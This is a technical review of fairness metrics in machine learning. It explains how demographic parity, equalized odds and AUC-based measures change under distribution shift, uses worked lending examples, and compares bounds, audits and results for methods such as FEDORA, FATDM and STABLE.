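Bargh and colleagues therefore urge analysts to compare base rates before they enforce parity. This is good advice, but analysts can't compute base rates without true labels, and parity is most attractive when those labels are missing. Bargh and colleagues point out that many legal frameworks use parity because it doesn't require true labels.

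The conflict can also come from wrong labels. In the earlier example of faulty records, 60 of 100 borrowers in each group repaid, but the bank recorded 30 of group B's repayers as defaulters. A classifier that selects exactly the borrowers who repaid satisfies parity and makes no mistakes, but its accuracy measured against the records is only 85%. A classifier that reproduces the records has a measured accuracy of 100%, although its true accuracy is 85%.

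Fairness constraints can raise true accuracy when the training data is biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) showed this for data that misrepresents one group, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extended the result to any data distribution. The extension requires that the most accurate classifier already be fair and robust, and that the bias meet certain conditions. It also uses equal true positive rates as the constraint, so it doesn't show that demographic parity would have the same effect.

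The benchmark *ABCFair* (2024) trains models on the biased labels of a school-performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. As usual, accuracy on the biased labels fell as fairness rose, but accuracy on the unbiased labels rose with fairness. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is only one dataset, but few others have both kinds of label.

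However, biased labels alone don't justify exact parity. If the true base rates in the bank's case were 0.60 and 0.50, correcting the records would remove two thirds of the recorded difference, but under parity the two groups' error rates would still add up to at least 0.10.

### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap can come from raising one group's selection rate, lowering the other's, or both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured which of these happens. They applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks, using four types of model on each of eight pairings of a dataset and a sensitive attribute. The datasets covered income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. They ran each of the 256 combinations of method and task 20 times and counted statistically significant changes. The "privileged" group is the one that models tend to favour.

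| Rate | Group | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Privileged | 133 (52.0%) | 19 (7.4%) |
| Selection rate | Unprivileged | 8 (3.1%) | 164 (64.1%) |
| True positive rate | Privileged | 130 (50.8%) | 19 (7.4%) |
| True positive rate | Unprivileged | 11 (4.3%) | 142 (55.5%) |

When fairness improved more, both rates fell more for the privileged group and rose more for the unprivileged group. Part of this follows from the definition of the DP gap, which is the difference between the two groups' selection rates and can't shrink unless at least one of them changes. It is more informative that both groups' rates usually changed, since the definition doesn't require that.

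Chen and colleagues call the pattern "zero-sum", although their averages don't support a fixed trade-off between the two groups' selection rates. Adversarial training and FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic training cases and removes labels it identifies as biased, both lowered the privileged group's average selection rate from 0.489 to 0.462. But FairSMOTE raised the unprivileged group's rate by 0.049, about eight times the 0.006 increase from adversarial training.

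Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why training tends to lower one group's rates. Reversing a model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The model therefore loses the least accuracy if it reaches parity by accepting some people it would have rejected in one group and rejecting some it would have accepted in the other.

They use "levelling down" for losses that don't help the worse-off group. In their example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this only makes the system miss more cancers.

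Chen and colleagues' results are mostly not levelling down in this sense, because the unprivileged group usually gained. Clearer cases of levelling down appear in Tomar's (2025) *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, which tested several methods on US census data with held-out states and years. Setting separate thresholds to equalise the groups' error rates cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off group. Balanced accuracy fell less, by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap came within a point of ordinary training's accuracy, so an auditor would have rejected nearly all of these models.

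Something similar happened in advertising after Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2022 to make the audience for housing adverts better match the eligible users by sex and race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical adverts, one with the new system and one without. The system reduced the disparities, but the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget. In four of six pairs for a hair product, both groups saw the advert less. There were only six pairs, and the two adverts in each went to different audiences, so chance may explain part of this result.

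Whether a fall in the privileged group's rates is an improvement depends on what the other group gains. If the bank can afford only 70 loans, every extra loan to group B must come from group A, and the question is who has the better claim. Diagnoses aren't limited in this way, so one group can receive more without the other receiving fewer. It also matters who in the privileged group loses. Refusing more defaulters corrects an undeserved advantage, but a lower true positive rate means refusing more people who would have repaid. The privileged group's true positive rate fell in about half of Chen and colleagues' combinations.

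A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, can defend even a loss that helps nobody. Philosophers usually reply with the levelling-down objection, that a change can't be better if it is worse for some people and better for no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers seldom hold this view but adopt it by accident, because their measures record only differences between groups. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. In the lending example, a minimum selection rate of 50% would rule out the two parity classifiers that refuse repayers in group A. The minimum would also mean accepting 30 defaulters in group B, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm the borrower as well as the bank.

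Chen and colleagues tried a related remedy, applying MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower one in only one. The unprivileged group's selection rate was no lower in any task, and accuracy was about the same in 28. But the DP gap was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in one. An analyst who saw only accuracy and the DP gap would have preferred applying MirrorFair to everyone, even though that lowered the privileged group's selection rate without raising the unprivileged group's. This is a good reason to report each group's selection rate and true positive rate before and after any correction.

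## What each measure does when the test domain changes

If the bank keeps its model and threshold but starts lending in a new city, any change in its fairness figures must come from the applicants. Which figures change depends on how the new applicants differ from the old ones.

### New base rates within groups

In a group-conditional prevalence shift, base rates change, but repayers in each group have the same mix of features as before, and so do defaulters. A fixed model gives the same features the same score. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, within each group, repayers' scores therefore have the same distribution in both cities, as do defaulters' scores. Each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) then stay the same at any threshold, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in the source still satisfies it in the target.

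The selection rate can change because it mixes repayers and defaulters. In a group with base rate p, the model selects a share TPR of the positives and a share FPR of the negatives, so

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The second form is linear in p. The better the classifier separates repayers from defaulters, the steeper the line, and the more a change in the base rate moves the selection rate.

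Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each of two equally sized groups. Half of each group repays in the source city, but only 20% of group B repays in the target city.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, A and B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| DP gap | 0 | 0.18 |
| DP ratio | 1 | 0.64 |
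| AUC_fair on hard predictions | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Differences in TPR and FPR | 0 | 0 |

The model has exact demographic parity in the source domain but fails the four-fifths rule in the target domain, even though it would make the same decision about any given applicant in both.

Accuracy stays at 80% only because the classifier correctly classifies 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters, so the mix of the two doesn't affect it. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1, accuracy in group B would rise from 75% to 84% as the group's base rate fell, while the DP ratio would drop from 1 to 0.57. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, accuracy in group B would fall from 75% to 66%.

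The bank's approvals in group B would also become much riskier. Out of every 100 people in group B, the classifier in the table now selects 16 repayers and 16 defaulters, so only half of the approved borrowers repay, compared with 80% in the source. Neither accuracy nor equalized odds reflects this drop.

A prevalence shift can also bring a model closer to parity. The bank's original classifier had the same TPR and FPR in both groups, base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, and a DP gap of 0.18. If the base rates move to 0.50 and 0.40, the selection rates become 0.50 and 0.44. The gap shrinks to 0.06, the ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.88, and the model passes the four-fifths rule without any correction. If both original base rates rise by ten points instead, the gap stays at 0.18 and the ratio rises only to 0.71.

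### Why parity seldom survives new base rates

Parity could in principle hold in both cities. To see when, write D_A and D_B for each group's TPR − FPR, and p′ for the base rates in the target. Parity in the source means that

FPR_A + p_A × D_A = FPR_B + p_B × D_B

and parity in the target means the same with p′_A and p′_B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(p′_A − p_A) × D_A = (p′_B − p_B) × D_B

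An uninformative classifier, with D_A and D_B both zero, always satisfies this. For an informative one, the changes in base rates have to offset each other exactly:

(p′_A − p_A) / (p′_B − p_B) = D_B / D_A

If the classifier is equally informative in both groups (D_A = D_B), demographic parity still holds after the shift only if both base rates change by the same number of percentage points. If D_A is twice D_B, group B's base rate must change by twice as many points as group A's. A disease or a recession would change the base rates in these proportions only by coincidence. If only group B's base rate changes, parity holds only when D_B is zero, meaning the classifier is useless in that group.

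Changing base rates by the same proportion in both groups isn't enough to preserve demographic parity, although Asiaee and Aryan also describe the exception this way in a remark. Suppose the base rates are 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Separate thresholds give group A a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and group B rates of 0.88 and 0.28. Both selection rates are 0.46. If both base rates halve while the true and false positive rates stay the same, the selection rates become 0.28 and 0.37, a gap of 0.09.

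The researchers tested the theory on synthetic data with two groups, varying the groups' base rates in the target domain from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized-odds gap, measured here as the sum of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, stayed near 0.03 throughout. The demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to over 0.2, close to the values the formula predicted from the source data. Because they built the shift to meet their condition, the test only checks the arithmetic.

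### The AUC measures under the same shift

The AUC measures stay the same because the score distributions they compare haven't changed. Group A's within-group AUC compares the scores of its repayers and defaulters, while xAUC(A, B) compares the scores of group A's repayers with those of group B's defaulters. The disparity between the two xAUCs also stays the same, since neither of them changes.

AUC_fair compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B. Splitting the pairs by true label gives

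AUC_fair = p_A p_B × P(S_A⁺ > S_B⁺) + p_A(1 − p_B) × P(S_A⁺ > S_B⁻) + (1 − p_A) p_B × P(S_A⁻ > S_B⁺) + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) × P(S_A⁻ > S_B⁻)

with ties counted as half. The shift leaves the four probabilities alone but changes their weights. For the classifier in the table, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Base rates of 0.5 and 0.5 give an AUC_fair of 0.50, and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.59.

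AUC_fair also drifts when the model gives graded scores. If the scores don't depend on group once the label is known, and the model's AUC is 0.85, the same change in base rates moves AUC_fair from 0.50 to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.605. AUC_fair would drift further for a model with a higher AUC.

Overall AUC can also change, because the shift alters the proportion of each kind of pair. In the earlier example, pairs of a group B repayer and a group A defaulter had an AUC of only 0.60. They made up 12% of all pairs, and the overall AUC was 0.82. If the two groups' base rates of 0.60 and 0.30 were swapped, those pairs would make up 42% of the total and the overall AUC would fall to 0.74. The model would still rank each kind of pair exactly as before, but an analyst who saw only the overall AUC might conclude that it ranks people less well in the new city.

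### When every score falls by the same amount

As an example of covariate shift, suppose a recession lowers every applicant's income and every score falls by the same amount. The scores are on an unbounded scale, such as the log odds of repaying. In the source domain, each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 in group A and 0 in group B. The threshold is 0.25.

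If all scores fall by 1.75 and the bank keeps its threshold, the bank makes the same decisions as if the scores had not changed and the threshold had risen to 2. The table also shows the opposite case, a boom that raises every score by 1.75.

| Change in all scores | Effective threshold | A selected | B selected | DP gap | DP ratio | AUC_fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 1.75 | −1.5 | 98% | 93% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
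| None | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Fall of 1.75 | 2 | 7% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The model looks much fairer in the recession when measured by the DP gap, but only because the bank now refuses nearly everybody. It looks much less fair when measured by the DP ratio, since a member of group A is now about three times as likely to get a loan as a member of the other group. AUC_fair is unchanged. In the boom, the DP gap is the same as in the recession, but the ratio is close to 1.

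If the scores are correct log-odds and the groups are the same size, accuracy rises from about 68% to about 79% in the recession. This is only slightly better than refusing everybody, which would be right about 78% of the time because most applicants would now default.

Covariate shift can also change the label-based measures (TPR, FPR, within-group AUC and xAUC). When all scores fall, the people who repay are a different cross-section of applicants, so the distribution of their scores can change shape.

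AUC_fair stays constant in this example because the recession lowers both groups' scores equally. If group B's scores fall by 1 and group A's stay the same, AUC_fair rises from 0.64 to 0.86, the DP gap rises from 0.20 to 0.49, and the DP ratio falls to 0.18. A change in AUC_fair therefore means that the groups' scores have moved relative to each other. If only the DP gap changes, this suggests that the whole population has moved relative to the threshold.

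### Changes in group sizes or in labels alone

In a demographic shift, only the group sizes change. The DP gap, the DP ratio and AUC_fair don't change, because each is computed from score distributions within groups. Equalized odds, within-group AUC and xAUC are stable for the same reason. Asiaee and Aryan note that their results still hold if group sizes change at the same time as base rates.

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so it can change when the mix of groups changes, even if accuracy within each group stays the same. A model that correctly classifies 90% of group A and 70% of group B is 80% accurate overall when the groups are equal in size. If group B grows to four fifths of applicants, overall accuracy falls to 74%. A drop in accuracy in a new city may therefore mean only that the group the model classifies less accurately makes up a larger share of applicants there.

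A demographic shift can still change the measured demographic parity gap through sampling error. If both groups have a true selection rate of 50%, the measured gap averages about 0.09 when one group has 380 people and the other has 20, compared with 0.04 when each has 200.

Under concept shift, only the chance of a positive label for a given input changes. The model still makes the same predictions, so the DP gap, the DP ratio and AUC_fair can't change, but accuracy and the label-based measures can. A hospital that monitored only parity in its predictions would therefore not detect that they had gone out of date.

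### Correcting for new base rates without labels

When a bank enters a new city, it knows who has applied for a loan but not who will repay. Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction for this situation, TAP-GPPS, which assumes a group-conditional prevalence shift. It needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, with each person's group recorded.

The first step estimates each group's new base rate. One way is to solve the selection-rate formula for p:

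p = (selection rate in the target − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked example, the bank's model selects 32% of group B in the new city. The bank knows the TPR and FPR from the source, so it can calculate the base rate as (0.32 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.20. The other way to estimate the base rate is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between adjusting the scores to the current estimate and averaging the adjusted scores to get a better one.

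The second step corrects the scores with Bayes' rule. If a group's base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the odds that a random member repays fall from 1 to 0.25, so the correction divides each member's odds by four. A score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 0.50.

The third step sets a separate threshold for each group so that both have the same selection rate. The algorithm tries many common selection rates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate the error without target labels because each group's error rate is

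p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR

and the first step has supplied the missing p. Group sizes come directly from the target data.

The main experiment used synthetic data in which one group's base rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other's fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The "thresholds only" method equalises selection rates using the uncorrected scores. The "tuned with target labels" method uses labels from the target domain, which a real bank wouldn't have yet.

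| Method | Accuracy | DP gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| Thresholds only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| TAP-GPPS, with EM | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Tuned with target labels | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 |

TAP-GPPS removed about four fifths of the DP gap and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. But adjusting the thresholds alone did almost as well, and the difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the variation between runs. This is expected because the Bayes correction keeps everyone in the same order within their group, so at any common selection rate, such as the top 30% of each group, the two methods select the same people. The correction can help only in choosing that rate.

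Restoring demographic parity with new thresholds also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to 0.152. The unadapted model's error rates had stayed nearly equal across groups despite the shift.

The second set of results came from the Adult census data, resampled to change the base rates of high income by sex.

| Target base rates | DP gap before | DP gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
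|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |

Enforcing parity lowered accuracy by half a percentage point when the base rates were close and by 2.5 points when they were further apart, consistent with the base-rate bound. With base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, the correction reduced the parity gap from 0.216 to 0.006 and left accuracy at 0.806. In the first row, the gap without adaptation is 0.149, about three times the difference in base rates. Unequal error rates must account for much of that gap, so similar base rates in a new city do not guarantee parity.

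About 500 unlabelled target cases per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05 in the synthetic data. The bank would also need to know every applicant's group to estimate the base rates and apply the thresholds.

The assumption about the shift matters less for parity than for accuracy. Selection rates don't involve labels, so a bank with enough target data can equalise them after any kind of shift. But if the model selects 32% of group B because a recession has changed the features of repayers, the first step will still return a base rate of 0.20, and the estimated error may be badly wrong. A method that needs target data is domain adaptation, so it can't help a developer who has to choose a model before seeing anyone from the new city.

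### How far the gap can move after a known shift

A developer in that position may at least want an upper limit on unfairness in the target. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive limits for a fixed classifier when someone can say how large the shift might be. They had already shown that equalized odds survives a change in base rates within groups. For the DP gap under such a change, their limit for two groups is

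target gap ≤ source gap + |p′_A − p_A| × |D_A| + |p′_B − p_B| × |D_B|

In the first worked example, the source gap is 0, only group B's base rate changes, and D_B is 0.6. The limit is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which equals the actual gap. The limit is looser when both base rates move the same way, because it adds the two changes as if both widened the gap. When the bank's base rates both rise by ten points, the limit is 0.30 but the gap stays at 0.18.

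For covariate shift, they give each person in the source a weight equal to how much more common that person's features are in the target, within the same group. A weight of 2 means twice as common. The target selection rate is then the weighted average of the source decisions, and the change in it equals the covariance between weights and decisions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

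target gap ≤ source gap + √(r_A(1 − r_A)V_A) + √(r_B(1 − r_B)V_B)

where r is a group's selection rate in the source and V is the variance of its weights. The limit is most sensitive to the shift when a group's selection rate is near 50%.

This limit is useless when it exceeds 1, because no gap can be larger than that. If the score is the only feature and falls by 1.75 standard deviations, as in the recession, V is about 20 and the limit is 4.6, while the actual gap is 0.04. In this example, the limit exceeds 1 once the scores move by about 0.7 standard deviations.

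Chen, Raab and colleagues tested both limits on US census survey data from 1.6 million people, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and comparing men with women. A statistical test suggested that states differed mainly in their residents' features, and that the main change within states from 2014 to 2018 was in the share of high earners. For the changes over time, the base-rate limit exceeded the actual increase in the gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the covariate limit was useful only at some thresholds. Neither limit applies when features and base rates shift together, a case the researchers leave to future work. This is a serious restriction if, as Barrainkua and colleagues think, most real shifts are combinations.

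### Bounds for a domain nobody has seen

Other bounds are meant to cover a target domain the developer knows nothing about. They all require some distance between datasets, usually the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap.

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, bound the violation of equalized odds in an unseen target by the sum of three terms:

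- the average violation in the source domains;
- the distance from the target to the nearest source;
- the largest distance between any two sources, measured on the features that the model has learned to extract.

The distances are measured separately for each combination of label and group, so a change only in the base rates within groups adds nothing to them, which agrees with the invariance result. Training can reduce the first and third terms but not the second, which depends on data that the developer doesn't have.

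Fairness carries over exactly if the extracted features have the same distribution in every source domain for each label and group, and the target domain is a mixture of the sources. A new city might plausibly be a mixture of the cities in the training data, but a collection of sketches isn't a mixture of photographs and cartoons, however many of each the developer has. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fairness may also carry over when they fail.

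Zhao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for demographic parity in support of FEDORA, their own training method:

target gap ≤ average source gap + √2 × (distance from target to nearest source) + √2 × (largest distance between sources)

The distances here are between whole datasets, including features, groups and labels. They acknowledge that the second term is "uncontrollable during training".

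The constant √2 in the theorem's bound is too small. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the model has a single yes-or-no feature that it copies as its prediction, and the label always matches that feature. In every source domain, both groups have a selection rate of 0.5. In the target domain, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4. The first and third terms of the bound are 0, and the distance from source to target is about 0.07, so the theorem's bound on the gap is at most 0.10, but the actual gap is 0.20.

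The error comes from treating a change in the share of the whole population as a change in a group's selection rate. Moving 1% of the whole population, all from group B, across the threshold changes group B's selection rate by two percentage points when the group is half of the population, and by ten points when it is a tenth. When group sizes are the same in every domain, dividing the constant by the smaller group's share corrects the theorem. For equal groups this doubles the constant, and the limit in the example becomes just over 0.20. If the smaller group is a tenth of the population, the constant has to be ten times as large.

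Even the corrected theorem gives only a weak guarantee in practice. With equal groups, a distance of 0.1 to the nearest source adds 0.28 to the limit on the DP gap, nearly three times the conventional tolerance. In the handwritten-digit benchmark used to test the method, hardly any image could belong to two of the colour domains, so the distances are at their maximum and the second term alone exceeds 1. Since the DP gap can never be larger than 1, the theorem does not restrict it on this benchmark.

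For a classifier that is already trained, the three-term upper bound is also looser than it needs to be. The same proof bounds the target gap by the gap in any one source plus a multiple of the distance between that source and the target, and the smallest of these bounds is never larger than their average. The three-term bound is useful for guiding training, since it suggests making the model fair in each source and making the features it extracts similar across sources. A smaller upper bound doesn't mean that one model will be fairer than another in the target, because the bounds describe the worst case and a model with a large bound may still have a gap of zero.

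### Worst-case audits

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, start from the test data and search for the least fair dataset within a chosen distance. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one dataset into another. It depends on how far cases have to move, so it stays informative when two datasets don't overlap. The model passes the audit if its fairness gap on the least fair dataset is below a tolerance.

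The simplest version allows every person's features to move by at most δ. To make the gap as large as possible in group A's favour, the worst case moves every rejected member of group A who is within δ of the decision boundary to the accepted side, and every accepted member of group B within δ to the rejected side. Hence

worst gap in A's favour = (r_A − r_B) + (share of A rejected within δ) + (share of B accepted within δ)

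If both groups have a selection rate of 0.50, with 4% of group A just below the boundary and 6% of group B just above it, the worst gap in A's favour is 0.10. Swapping the groups' roles in the calculation gives the worst gap in B's favour. The audit's result therefore depends heavily on how many people the model narrowly accepts or rejects.

Another version limits the total distance people move, so some can move further if others stay put. The DRUNE algorithm first computes each person's distance from the boundary. It then moves people, starting with those who add the most to the gap per unit of distance, until it reaches the limit. Each person has a larger effect on the selection rate of a small group, so small groups are harder to certify. If 1% of all cases are close to the boundary and the smaller group is a tenth of the population, the simplified test adds 0.10 to the current gap.

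The audit doesn't allow changes in anyone's group or label. Ehyaei and colleagues give such changes an infinite cost because they consider these records trustworthy. Every dataset in the search therefore has the same group sizes and base rates as the original, so a certificate doesn't cover the prevalence shift in the first worked example, where the DP gap went from 0 to 0.18.

Under covariate shift, the audit's worst-case gap can be far larger than the actual gap. In the recession example, with the score as the only feature and δ set at 1.75, the worst-case gap is 0.95 and the actual gap is 0.04. In the worst case, scores near the threshold rise in group A and fall in group B, whereas a recession lowers them in both. An auditor who knows that the groups' scores will move together needs a narrower set of possible datasets.

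The audit was tested on applications for home-equity credit. 10,000 models were each trained on a sample of 1,000 cases, and each model's worst-case unfairness was compared with its unfairness on the full dataset. The worst-case figure was usually higher, as the theory predicts for large enough samples. This is decent evidence that the audit accounts for sampling error, which was large on these data. It is little evidence of how the audit would perform in a new city, because the samples and the full dataset came from the same population. In a new city, the auditor has to choose δ without having seen the target population, just as the other bounds depend on a distance the auditor doesn't know.

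### Each measure under each shift

The table shows how a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold for each group behaves. Every measure in the table can change under covariate shifts other than an equal change in all scores.

Dependence shift has no column because its definition doesn't specify which feature distribution stays the same. If the association between label and group changes but the distribution of features for each combination of label and group doesn't, the first column applies. If the distribution of features within each group stays the same instead, the concept-shift column applies and the label-blind measures can't change.

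| Measure | Prevalence shift within groups | Equal fall in all scores | Concept shift | Demographic shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can change | Can change | Can change | Changes if the groups' accuracies differ |
| DP gap | Usually changes | Can change; 0.20 to 0.04 in the example | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| DP ratio | Usually changes | Can change; 0.67 to 0.34 in the example | Unchanged | Unchanged |
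| AUC_fair | Usually changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Equalized-odds gap | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Within-group AUC and xAUC | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Overall AUC | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

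## Choosing a method for an unseen domain

A developer with data only from the source domains has to choose a method before seeing any results from the target. Choosing the method that does best on held-out source data works fairly well for accuracy but much less well for fairness. A model's fairness gap in the source can be a poor guide to its gap in the target, and the ranking of methods often changes with the measure or the dataset.

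### Trade-off curves

Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy they give up for fairness, so a comparison at one setting may reflect the setting more than the method. In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trace a curve of accuracy against fairness. They vary their own method's setting, λ, from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Their network takes λ as an extra input, so training it once gives them all 100 models.

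A model is discarded if another is at least as accurate and at least as fair. The remaining models form the Pareto front. The front's score is the area it dominates on a graph of accuracy against unfairness, and a larger area means a better set of options.

The tests cover three datasets, each with an unseen target domain:

- CelebA: predicting hair colour, with people who have bangs as the target.
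- AffectNet: predicting facial expressions, with children under ten as the target.
- Jigsaw: predicting how toxic a comment is, with attacks on identity as the target.

Lian and colleagues left out demographic parity because it ignores whether predictions are correct. They measured violations of equalized odds and of equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The table gives accuracy and the equalized-odds violation on the target domain, as percentages, for one model per method.

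| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA violation | AffectNet accuracy | AffectNet violation | Jigsaw accuracy | Jigsaw violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 | 14.2 | 62.8 | 15.0 | 82.4 | 17.8 |
| ERM with a domain penalty | 89.6 | 13.5 | 69.8 | 15.2 | 87.4 | 18.8 |
| ERM with a group penalty | 79.4 | 13.8 | 59.4 | 14.8 | 81.4 | 15.5 |
| FEDORA | 85.7 | 10.6 | 65.8 | 10.2 | 84.4 | 12.6 |
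| FATDM | 85.4 | 10.9 | 65.6 | 9.8 | 85.7 | 12.3 |
| ERM with both penalties | 88.7 | 8.2 | 68.9 | 8.4 | 86.3 | 9.7 |

The domain penalty pushes the network to extract features that don't depend on the source domain, and the group penalty does the same for group membership. The last row shows Lian and colleagues' own method, which also had the best Pareto front on every dataset. FATDM is Pham and colleagues' method.

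Whether FEDORA or FATDM is fairer depends on the measure and the dataset. On CelebA, FEDORA has the lower equalized-odds violation, but its equal-opportunity violation is higher, at 8.1% compared with 6.7% for FATDM. On AffectNet, FATDM has the lower equalized-odds violation, while FEDORA has the lower equal-opportunity violation, at 5.9% compared with 6.3%. Most of these differences are well under a percentage point and come from averages of three runs, so neither method is clearly better.

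The curves show what each method could achieve in the target if somebody chose λ with hindsight. To get a single model from each curve, Lian and colleagues take the point closest to the ideal corner, where accuracy is highest and the violation lowest. They appear to do this with results from the target, which requires labels that a developer choosing in advance doesn't have. The areas may also mislead, because the printed formula rescales each front by the range of its own points. If the researchers applied it to each method separately, a method with accuracies from 60% to 62% would fill the same scale as one with accuracies from 80% to 90%, and the areas would compare only the shapes of the curves.

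### Faces in four styles

For *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 pictures of faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They wanted the domains to differ more than those in earlier benchmarks, many of which just divide one dataset into parts. At least three people labelled each picture, and a majority vote decided the label.

In the fairness test, models predict whether a person is elderly, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute. The researchers held out each style in turn and averaged the results. They compared six training methods, including FLAIR, FCR and EIIL as well as FEDORA and FATDM, on this benchmark and two older ones, FairFace and UTK-FairFace. The table shows which method came first on each measure.

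| Benchmark and sensitive attribute | Highest accuracy | Smallest DP gap | Smallest equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | FEDORA, 92.42% | FLAIR, 0.101 | FEDORA, 0.102 |
| UTK-FairFace, gender | FEDORA, 90.12% | FCR, 0.082 | FEDORA, 0.102 |
| Face4FairShifts, gender | FLAIR, 82.25% | FEDORA, 0.125 | FEDORA, 0.132 |
| UTK-FairFace, race | FCR, 79.08% | EIIL, 0.103 | EIIL, 0.113 |
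| Face4FairShifts, race | FEDORA, 74.53% | FEDORA, 0.160 | FATDM, 0.145 |

No method leads on all three measures in any row. The clearest conflict is on UTK-FairFace with race, where EIIL has the smallest gaps and the lowest accuracy of the six methods, 72.83%. Some other first places mean very little because the margins are so small. On Face4FairShifts with gender, FLAIR is only 0.03 percentage points more accurate than FEDORA, and with race, FATDM's equalized-odds gap is only 0.001 smaller than FEDORA's.

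Methods perform more alike on the new benchmark in *Face4FairShifts* than on the older ones. This is a drawback for someone choosing a method, though the paper presents it as an advantage. With race as the sensitive attribute, the DP gaps of two methods differ by only 0.009 on average, so a few more training runs could easily change the ranking. The main results table gives the spread between methods but not the spread between runs of the same method, which a reader would need to judge these differences.

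### From California to eleven other states

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) trained models to predict income using data from 80,000 people in California, with race as the sensitive attribute. They tuned their own method on three other states and tested every method on a further 11, where the share of White residents ranges from 68% to 95%.

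Their method, STABLE, starts from the fact that a state's overall selection rate is an average of its groups' rates. If a share π of the population belongs to group 1, then

overall selection rate = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

where r₀ and r₁ are the selection rates of groups 0 and 1. If a model selects 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π goes from 0 to 1. The size of this fall is the DP gap, so a model with demographic parity has the same overall selection rate whatever the mix of groups. STABLE combines models trained on differently weighted versions of the data and keeps the overall rate close to a chosen level for a wide range of π.

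The researchers trained each method twice, once for demographic parity and once for equal opportunity. The first three columns of results below are for the parity models, and the last is for the equal opportunity models. "Rate error" is the largest difference in any test state between the overall selection rate and the chosen level. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

| Method | Accuracy | DP gap | Rate error | Gap in true positive rates |
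|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.751 | 0.122 (0.019) | 0.032 | 0.081 (0.022) |
| ERM with a fairness constraint | 0.760 | 0.079 (0.004) | 0.055 | 0.036 (0.008) |
| Post-processing | 0.753 | 0.040 (0.021) | 0.069 | 0.057 (0.023) |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 (0.003) | 0.015 | 0.022 (0.002) |
| STABLE, worst-case variant | 0.758 | 0.048 (0.006) | 0.036 | 0.022 (0.001) |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 (0.002) | 0.403 | 0.003 (0.001) |

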